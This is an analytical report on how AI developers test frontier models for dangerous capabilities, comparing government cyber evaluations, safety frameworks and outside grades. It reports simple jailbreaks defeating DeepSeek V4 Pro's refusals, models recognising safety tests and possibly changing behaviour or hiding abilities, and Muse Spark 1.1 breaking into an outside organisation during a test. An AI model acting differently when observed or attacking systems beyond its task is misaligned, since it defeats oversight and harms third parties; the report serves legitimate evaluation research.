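CAISI has also tested models from Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). In December 2025 it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) the following July. Two weeks later, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table gives one hacking result from each report.

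| Model | Released | Results published | Test | Score | Leading American score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | The Last Ones | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |

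The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, badly protected network once it has a way in. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks. The best American models did so in 20 on average.

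The institutes published these results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's parameters, so Moonshot still had time to reconsider. The report doesn't recommend a delay, but it warns that the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attacks.

CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of the ten exploit-writing tasks that had no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

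CAISI compares American and Chinese models under slightly different conditions. To measure hacking ability, it used versions of the American models without their outer filters, which requires the companies' cooperation. It could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Zhipu. But it left every model's trained refusals in place, although anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove them. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

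The government reports of 2026 also don't measure whether a Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is the most important biological question. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered and how much detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

### The British estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026 UK AISI published its own comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

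The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded novice to problems for someone with ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier.

On the second test, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4 Pro and wasn't a frontier model in cyber even then. DeepSeek therefore seems to have been more than seven months behind on long attacks, and the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. UK AISI gives this test less weight because it used only a few simulated networks.

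The institute sees the gap as a few months in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model of similar ability. Price makes the gap more worrying, because a long attack run cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models in the comparison, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

UK AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. However, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed models, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and the institute warns that open models may take longer to catch up with them. The two governments' results agree where they overlap, since CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

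### METR and FAR.AI

In 2025, METR tested how well DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models could carry out long tasks on their own. It judged DeepSeek's mid-2025 models to be roughly as capable as the leading models of late 2024, a lag similar to those the two governments later measured.

The non-profit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model refused every harmful request made directly, including requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Simple techniques for getting around its refusals succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time in every area, and the model remained almost as capable as before at biology, chemistry and coding. Like Enkrypt's test of Mistral's Pixtral models, this test mainly measured refusals.

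### Outside tests of Muse Spark

Meta's Muse Spark is a closed model, so outsiders needed Meta's help to test it before release. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, evaluated Muse Spark using its own sets of short tasks and multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved four of the six hardest short tasks at least once and handled many well-known techniques. In the multi-stage attacks, it sometimes broke in but couldn't reliably combine its skills into a complete operation.

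Irregular concluded that Muse Spark did not materially change the threat from cyberattacks, which is consistent with Meta's own rating. The agreement is reassuring, but the two assessments were not fully independent. Irregular was announcing a new working relationship with Meta, and Meta based its rating partly on Irregular's test.

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a later hacking exercise by the two companies. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), citing press reports, says that Irregular had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Realistic cyber tests can therefore harm people who never agreed to take part, especially if testers hurry and don't check that the environment is isolated.

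### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave better in a test than it would in use, or hide what it can do. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, found more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before.

Meta then checked whether this awareness had changed the model's behaviour, and found evidence that it had in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. Most of the affected tests came from outside Meta and used public material, which the model may have seen in training. In the dangerous capability tests, Muse Spark almost never mentioned that it might be being tested.

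These results make it less likely that Muse Spark hid dangerous abilities, but they can't exclude it. Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make a whole assessment look credible, and that no test of behaviour alone can rule this out. Meta also ran the follow-up itself and had an interest in finding that its release decision was sound.

Muse Spark may differ from other models more in how often it mentions being tested than in how well it can recognize tests, since a model that rarely mentions a test may still have noticed it. When Meta asked models directly whether they were in a test, Muse Spark scored 42.9 out of 100, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4.

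In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety testing group in Singapore, published a study of Chinese models. It adapted a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or plans to shut it down. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives these scores for evaluation awareness:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
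| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

According to The Next Web, the score reflects how often a model both recognised the scenario and changed its response. DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognised the fictional scenario as a test, but the researchers thought it was too weak at reasoning to act on this consistently. DeepSeek's low score is therefore not very reassuring, and if the researchers are right, later DeepSeek models will probably score higher.

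A model from Anthropic, which has strong ties to the AI safety community, scored highest, so those ties don't prevent the problem. Clement Neo, one of the group's founders, said the difference was that Western developers like Anthropic had done much more research on how to deal with it. Meta, which has weaker ties, did such research in its follow-up. The problem also affects compulsory testing of Chinese developers' models, because the government's content assessments rely on a model behaving the same way after its public release.

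Evaluation awareness is a greater problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model that suspects a test can easily behave well but can't solve a hacking challenge that is too hard for it. High scores like Kimi K3's are therefore solid evidence of ability, while low scores and good behaviour are less reliable evidence that a model is safe.

### Do outside tests replace a developer's own?

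If a government tests a company's models for free, the company may see less reason to pay for its own tests. The company may also test more so that outside findings don't surprise it. There is limited evidence of both effects.

xAI is the clearest example of a developer relying on outsiders. It had run *Cybench* on Grok 4 itself, but in August 2025 it relied on an outside comparison with human professionals instead of setting a cyber threshold that it could also have applied to later models.

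Zhipu may have tested more because of outside attention. In its July 2026 report, CAISI noted that Zhipu had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. Five weeks later Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, and its model card compared the two models on three cyber tests, including ExploitBench, which CAISI had used. Zhipu gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4, almost exactly the 24 per cent that UK AISI and CAISI had reported. But Zhipu also had safety and commercial reasons to publish, because GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

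Outside tests seem to have had little effect on DeepSeek. The company had reportedly evaluated its models for severe risks before CAISI published its first results on them, so those results can't have prompted that work. More than seven months after CAISI showed how easily a jailbreak could defeat DeepSeek's safeguards, Struppek and colleagues found that a publicly known jailbreak for the previous model still worked on V4 Pro. They tested it through DeepSeek's own online service, which the company could have fixed.

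Meta used outside testers alongside a large testing programme of its own. An external team found several ways around Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI assistant before launch. Testers working with a developer's consent can prompt fixes like these, which is mostly impossible when testing happens after release. For example, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came 22 days after the model's parameters became available, too late to influence the release.

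Mistral gets little attention of either kind. It has no known agreement with CAISI, and because it is French, it falls outside the AI Action Plan's instruction that the agency look at Chinese models. Both governments could download Mistral's open-weight models and run the hacking tests they used on GLM-5.2, but neither seems to have published results from such a test.

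## What the comparison shows and what could mislead it

The table lists each developer's first safety framework, its first published test of a dangerous capability, and the most demanding testing it has made public. It omits Magic, which published a framework in July 2024, because there is little public information about its ties to the AI safety community.

| Developer | Ties | First framework | First published capability test | Most demanding testing made public |
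|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | September 2023 | March 2024 | Uplift studies, thresholds, outside testers |
| OpenAI | Strong | December 2023 | March 2023 | Uplift studies, thresholds, outside testers |
| Google DeepMind | Strong | May 2024 | December 2023 | Agentic tasks, persuasion studies with people, thresholds, outside testers |
| Meta | Weak | February 2025 | July 2024 | Uplift studies in 2024; thresholds and outside testers in 2026 |
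| Amazon | Weak | February 2025 | July 2025 | Uplift studies, thresholds, outside review |
| xAI | Weak | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | August 2025 | Knowledge benchmarks, agentic tasks |
| Zhipu | Weak | None | August 2026 | Agentic cyber tasks |
| Naver | Weak | June 2024 | None found | None found |
| Microsoft, G42, Cohere | Weak | February 2025 | None found | None found |
| Nvidia | Weak | By March 2025 | None found | None found |
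| DeepSeek | Weak | None | None found | Refusal tests; any capability tests are private |
| Mistral, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent | Weak | None | None found | None found |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a test. Meta released a set of cybersecurity tests in December 2023, but they mostly measured whether models wrote insecure code or agreed to help with attacks. Zhipu reported a CyberGym score of 43.2 per cent for GLM-5 earlier in 2026, months before its model card for GLM-5.3. The Future of Life Institute did not count that score as risk assessment, presumably because Zhipu presented it as a sign of product quality.

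### How far behind the weakly tied developers were

The median publication date of the three strongly tied companies' first frameworks is 18 December 2023, the date of OpenAI's. Eight of the 14 weakly tied developers have published a framework, with a median date between 3 and 10 February 2025. By this measure, the weakly tied developers were just under 14 months behind.

Leaving out the six developers without a framework could make the group look faster than it was. But if we count those six as later than everyone else, the median lag is still about 14 months, because more than half of the group published one.

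xAI's draft makes more difference. If only the final version counts, xAI's own lag rises from 14 months to 20, and the median for all 14 developers rises to between 17 and 18 months.

The answer changes most if we measure lag by each developer's first published test instead of its first framework. The middle date for the strongly tied companies is again December 2023, although Google later revised its Gemini report, so some of the results in it may be a few months newer. Meta published its uplift studies seven months after that date, so its lag is half as long as for frameworks. Amazon's lag is 19 months, xAI's is 20 and Zhipu's is 32. The other ten developers have published no such test, so the group as a whole has no median lag. The ten include Naver, which was the first of the 14 to publish a framework.

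Many more companies therefore wrote frameworks than published test results. The order also varied. OpenAI, Google and Meta published test results before they had a framework, while Amazon and xAI wrote a framework for the Seoul deadline and published results five or six months later.

### What outside graders found

SaferAI graded all twelve published frameworks, including Magic's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions about them. Each of these four areas is worth a quarter of the total. Two researchers first scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others reviewed the scores. A firm promise earned more than a phrase like "we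 may consider".

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies more broadly. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades. "Risk assessment" is the area closest to dangerous capability testing.

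| Developer | SaferAI's score for the framework | Future of Life Institute, overall (out of 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | D+ |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
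| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D− |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Zhipu | No framework | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | No framework | 0.87 | F |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No framework | 0.33 | F |

SaferAI's median score was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve would score 51 per cent.

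The strongly tied companies averaged 29 per cent, and the eight weakly tied companies with a framework averaged 16 per cent. But the groups overlap, since Google DeepMind scored below both G42 and Meta. Google DeepMind scored 11 per cent on decision-making and oversight, lower than seven of the eight weakly tied companies. Meta and xAI scored highest of any company on working out step by step how a model could lead to a catastrophe.

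The two groups' scores do not overlap in the Future of Life Institute's index, where the strongly tied companies averaged 2.32 and the six others 0.75. One reason for the difference is that SaferAI graded only companies' written frameworks, while the institute also considered test results, research and conduct. Stelling and colleagues point to a similar contrast with AI Lab Watch, which also looked beyond frameworks and gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

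Some of these grades are already out of date. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, but Anthropic, Meta and xAI have all replaced their policies since then. The institute judged xAI on Grok 4.1 and Zhipu on GLM-5, so it could not credit Zhipu for the GLM-5.3 tests.

The institute also left out Amazon, which matters for one of its main findings, that none of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on the flagship model it graded. Anthropic had run such trials on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, but not on Opus 4.7. Amazon reported a trial of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 people in January 2026. On this kind of test, then, a developer with weak ties to the safety community was doing at least as much as the leading companies.

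### What each explanation predicts

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field similar: demands from governments and others they depend on, imitation of successful organisations when nobody is sure what works, and shared standards that professionals bring from their training and networks. These correspond closely to law, imitation and the safety community's influence.

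A fourth explanation, rising capability, needs no outside pressure. A company may simply start testing when its own models become good enough to worry it. If one of the four were the main cause, the cases should look roughly like this:

| Explanation | Timing | Content | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community influence | Soon after particular people join or advise the company | Methods those people already used, and dangers they already worried about | More than laws or competitors require |
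| Imitation | Soon after the leaders publish | The leaders' structure, terms and numbers | A good document with less testing behind it |
| Law | Close to legal deadlines | The wording of the statute or code | What the law requires, published only where the law requires publication |
| Rising capability | When a model improves sharply, whatever the date | The dangers where the model is strongest | Harder tests once a model passes the easy ones |

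### How well the predictions fit

The safety community's influence is clearest in the choice of tests. xAI named tests that its adviser had helped write, and did so before the public could read about them. Meta's 2026 assessment used tests by people the company had recently hired.

The dangers that companies chose to cover also fit this explanation. METR's December 2025 comparison shows that all three strongly tied companies covered automated AI research, a long-standing concern of the safety community. Of the eight weakly tied companies with a framework, only Microsoft and Amazon covered it, the two that invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven of the eight covered biological or chemical weapons, which governments have worried about for decades. Concern about automated AI research seems to have spread mainly to companies with close business ties to a strongly tied developer. But this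 pattern rests on only two companies, and both also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, as does Meta, which did not cover automated AI research.

The AI safety community's influence explains the timing much less well. xAI had a well-connected adviser for two years before it published a test result. Meta ran its uplift studies before it hired the people whose influence might have explained them. Mistral's chief executive came from Google DeepMind but didn't bring that company's safety concerns to Mistral.

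Imitation explains the structure of the frameworks, such as Naver's testing schedule and Microsoft's four risk levels. SaferAI gave every company 10 per cent or less on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has listed in advance. Copying would explain this shared gap, but so would the difficulty of the task.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because others expect them to, then keep those structures separate from their daily work. This could explain why five of the eight weakly tied companies with a framework have published no dangerous capability results for a named model. It also fits METR's comparison, in which all three strongly tied companies said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, but only four of the eight others said so.

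Meta in 2024 and Zhipu in 2026 published demanding tests without having a framework. A company that mainly wanted to look responsible would probably have started with a framework, which takes less work. Imitation also doesn't easily explain why so many developers published frameworks in February 2025.

The Seoul deadline explains that rush better. Though it was not legally binding, DiMaggio and Powell grouped informal government pressure with formal rules, so it is closer to law than to imitation. Actual laws explain the dates and wording of later frameworks, especially xAI's. They are also consistent with Mistral's silence, since the EU mostly lets companies report in private.

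The law explains the tests themselves less well. Meta's uplift studies came a year before the EU's duties began, and no Chinese rule seems to have required Zhipu to test GLM-5.3 for hacking ability or delay its release. Amazon may have been preparing for the EU's duties, since it published its first results only weeks before they began, but its later uplift studies went well beyond what the law required.

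Rising capability is the explanation that best fits Zhipu's case. The company tested the ability that had improved sharply, found it stronger than expected and held the model back. Meta likewise raised Muse Spark's cyber rating when the model's hacking score jumped.

Developers did not always publish more about safety when their models were more capable. Llama 4 was more capable than Llama 3, but Meta published less about it. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, although the model scored almost three times as high as expert virologists. Naver wrote a framework when its models were far behind the leading ones. The effect of capability is also hard to separate from the effect of law, because the EU and California both use training compute to decide which models to regulate. When a company trains a much larger model, the model gains new abilities and the company takes on new legal duties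 at about the same time.

No single explanation fits every case, and several may apply to the same company. A company may write a framework because of a deadline, copy the framework's structure from a competitor, adopt tests that new staff bring with them, and run harder tests because its model improved.

### Influence that crossed between the groups

A good natural experiment needs groups that formed almost as if by chance, as Thad Dunning explains in *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* (2012). A famous example is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies supplied water to similar houses in the same streets, and one drew its water from a part of the Thames full of sewage. Its customers had more than eight times as many cholera deaths per house as the other company's. Few residents had chosen their water company, so bad water was a much better explanation than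 differences between the households.

AI developers are much less comparable. One problem is that the safety community influenced both the developers with strong ties to it and those with weak ties. In *Planning of Experiments* (1958), the statistician David Cox set out the condition that one subject's treatment should not affect the others. Statisticians call a breach of this condition interference. For example, if vaccinated people no longer infect their unvaccinated neighbours, a trial that compares the two groups will underestimate how well the vaccine works.

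A little algebra shows the size of the problem. Let *b* be the amount of testing a developer would do without any influence from the safety community, *d* the extra testing from strong ties, and *s* the extra testing from influence that reaches weakly tied developers:

observed gap = (*b* + *d*) − (*b* + *s*) = *d* − *s*

If strong ties added ten units of testing at the developers that had them, and indirect influence added six units at developers with weak ties, the gap between the two groups would be only four units, so this interference makes the community's influence look smaller than it was.

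METR and SaferAI both helped G42 develop its framework, so its third place in SaferAI's ranking doesn't show that a company can write a relatively good framework without the safety community. Taking G42 out of the weakly tied group lowers that group's average from 16 to 15 per cent, which slightly widens the gap.

The Seoul commitments, the EU Code and SB 53 create the same bias, because people from the safety community helped to shape or promote all three. A researcher who compares Meta before and after the laws took effect, and credits the whole change to law, would count Meta's new loss-of-control thresholds as evidence against community influence, even though concern about loss of control came largely from that community. The law would still deserve credit for making the concern harder to ignore.

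Influence can also lower standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. One expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If companies with weak ties to the safety community copy these weaker promises, both groups could get worse while the gap between them stays the same. The gap could even shrink because the leaders got worse. Google DeepMind's grade for its framework, for instance, fell from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to C in July 2026.

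### Differences that were there from the start

The comparison makes ties to the safety community look more influential than they are, because companies chose their ties and some of the difference in testing reflects what their founders already believed. A founder who worries about catastrophe is more likely both to seek the community's advice and to pay for tests. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly over safety and would almost certainly have tested their models without ARC Evals' advice.

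xAI shows that the bias has limits, because Musk's long-standing worries about AI did not lead to early testing. What a company's managers do with such beliefs may matter more.

The developers with weak ties also had less capable models, on average, so they had less reason to test. This also makes the effect of ties look larger than it is. Cohere, Naver and Mistral might all have tested more if their models had been the best in the world.

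UK AISI's estimates give a rough idea of the size of this bias. They put the leading open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking. If weakly tied developers had written their frameworks at the same capability level as the leaders, their frameworks would have come six to ten months later. The actual lag was about 14 months, so other factors would have to explain the remaining four to eight months. This estimate is crude, because hacking is only one danger and not all of these developers released open-weight models.

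Comparing models of similar ability avoids some of the problem. Meta published far more about Muse Spark than xAI did about Grok 4.5, although both models scored far above expert virologists and the same laws cover both companies. Low capability can't explain that difference, and neither can weak ties to the safety community, since both developers are in the weakly tied group.

### Open release and country

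Open release could bias the comparison in either direction. A developer can't recall a model it has released openly, so it has more reason to test the model first, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, but also more reason to withhold a bad result. None of the strongly tied companies releases its flagship model openly, while Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu all do. Some of the gap in published tests may therefore come from how companies release their models rather than from their ties.

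The effect of country is even harder to separate from the effect of ties. The strongly tied companies are all American except Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American owner. China and continental Europe have no strongly tied developer to compare with DeepSeek or Mistral, so nobody can tell whether strong ties would have made a Chinese company publish more.

In the Future of Life Institute's index, the six weakly tied companies score an average of 1.56 points lower than the strongly tied ones. The two American companies among the six, Meta and xAI, score an average of 1.33 points lower. Country therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap, though an average of two companies is weak evidence.

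The institute tried to correct for this by giving its experts a summary of Chinese rules and explaining that Chinese companies often respond to draft standards and official guidance, while American companies more often make voluntary promises. An index that rewards published promises will tend to favour the American approach, even if the Chinese one leads to just as much testing.

### What companies publish and who grades them

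All of these comparisons measure what companies publish. If developers with weak ties to the safety community keep more of their tests private, the gap in published tests will exaggerate the gap in actual testing. This bias probably applies to DeepSeek and may apply to Mistral.

Comparing frameworks creates the opposite bias, because a company can score well for promises it doesn't keep. A weakly tied developer with a good document can therefore look closer to the leaders than it is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underrated companies that do more than they write down and overrated those that do less, and they could not tell which were which without independent audits.

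Wang and colleagues noted a related problem in their study of the White House commitments, where companies controlled their scores by deciding what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute partly addressed this with a survey, but only five of the nine companies answered. Those five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu) are also the top five in the index. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, or answering may have raised their grades.

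Most of the graders come from the AI safety community or close to it, which probably exaggerates the effect of a developer's ties to that community. METR, which counts the elements that frameworks have in common, also introduced the idea of such frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's panel included David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Sneha Revanur, whose organisation sponsored SB 53. One of the six areas in the institute's index is "existential safety", and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could therefore test its models well and still lose points for disagreeing with the institute.

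Graders may also be quicker to notice companies they already know. According to METR's later edition, its first comparison, in August 2024, covered only the three strongly tied companies, although Naver and Magic had published frameworks by then. METR may have left them out for an ordinary reason, such as the time it takes to write a report.

The bias doesn't seem large enough to account for the whole gap. Graders from the community gave Google DeepMind's framework a lower score than Meta's, and the institute's experts gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety. In risk assessment, where the experts could rely on published tests, all three strongly tied companies still scored higher than the rest. SaferAI's score for G42 warrants more caution because SaferAI had helped write the framework it was grading, as it disclosed in the paper.

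### Too few cases, and too closely connected

With so few companies, a pattern could also be a coincidence. If ties had nothing to do with the Future of Life Institute's scores, the chance that the three strongly tied companies would take the top three of the nine places would be 1 in 84, or about 1.2 per cent. In SaferAI's ranking of twelve frameworks, the same companies came first, second and fifth. On the same assumption, the chance of their doing at least that well, judged by the sum of their places, would be 4 in 220, or about 1.8 per cent.

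Both results would count as statistically significant by the usual standards. They make pure luck an unlikely explanation for the pattern, but they don't show whether ties to the AI safety community, founders' beliefs, stronger models or sympathetic graders caused it.

The calculation also treats each company as independent evidence. Francis Galton raised this problem in 1889, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in hundreds of societies. Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently. Neighbours could have copied each other, and ten societies that copied one custom should count as closer to one case than ten.

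The AI developers are not fully independent cases either. Six of them published frameworks within eight days because of the same deadline, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence about deadlines than to six. Meta and xAI both used tests from the partnership between the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and G42, and METR advised Anthropic, Amazon and G42. There are well under 17 independent cases, though it is impossible to say exactly how many.

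Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its founder and country stay the same. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta kept the same owner, released its models openly and faced no new legal duty to test. Its main formal change was adopting a safety framework, yet it published less about Llama 4 than about Llama 3.1.
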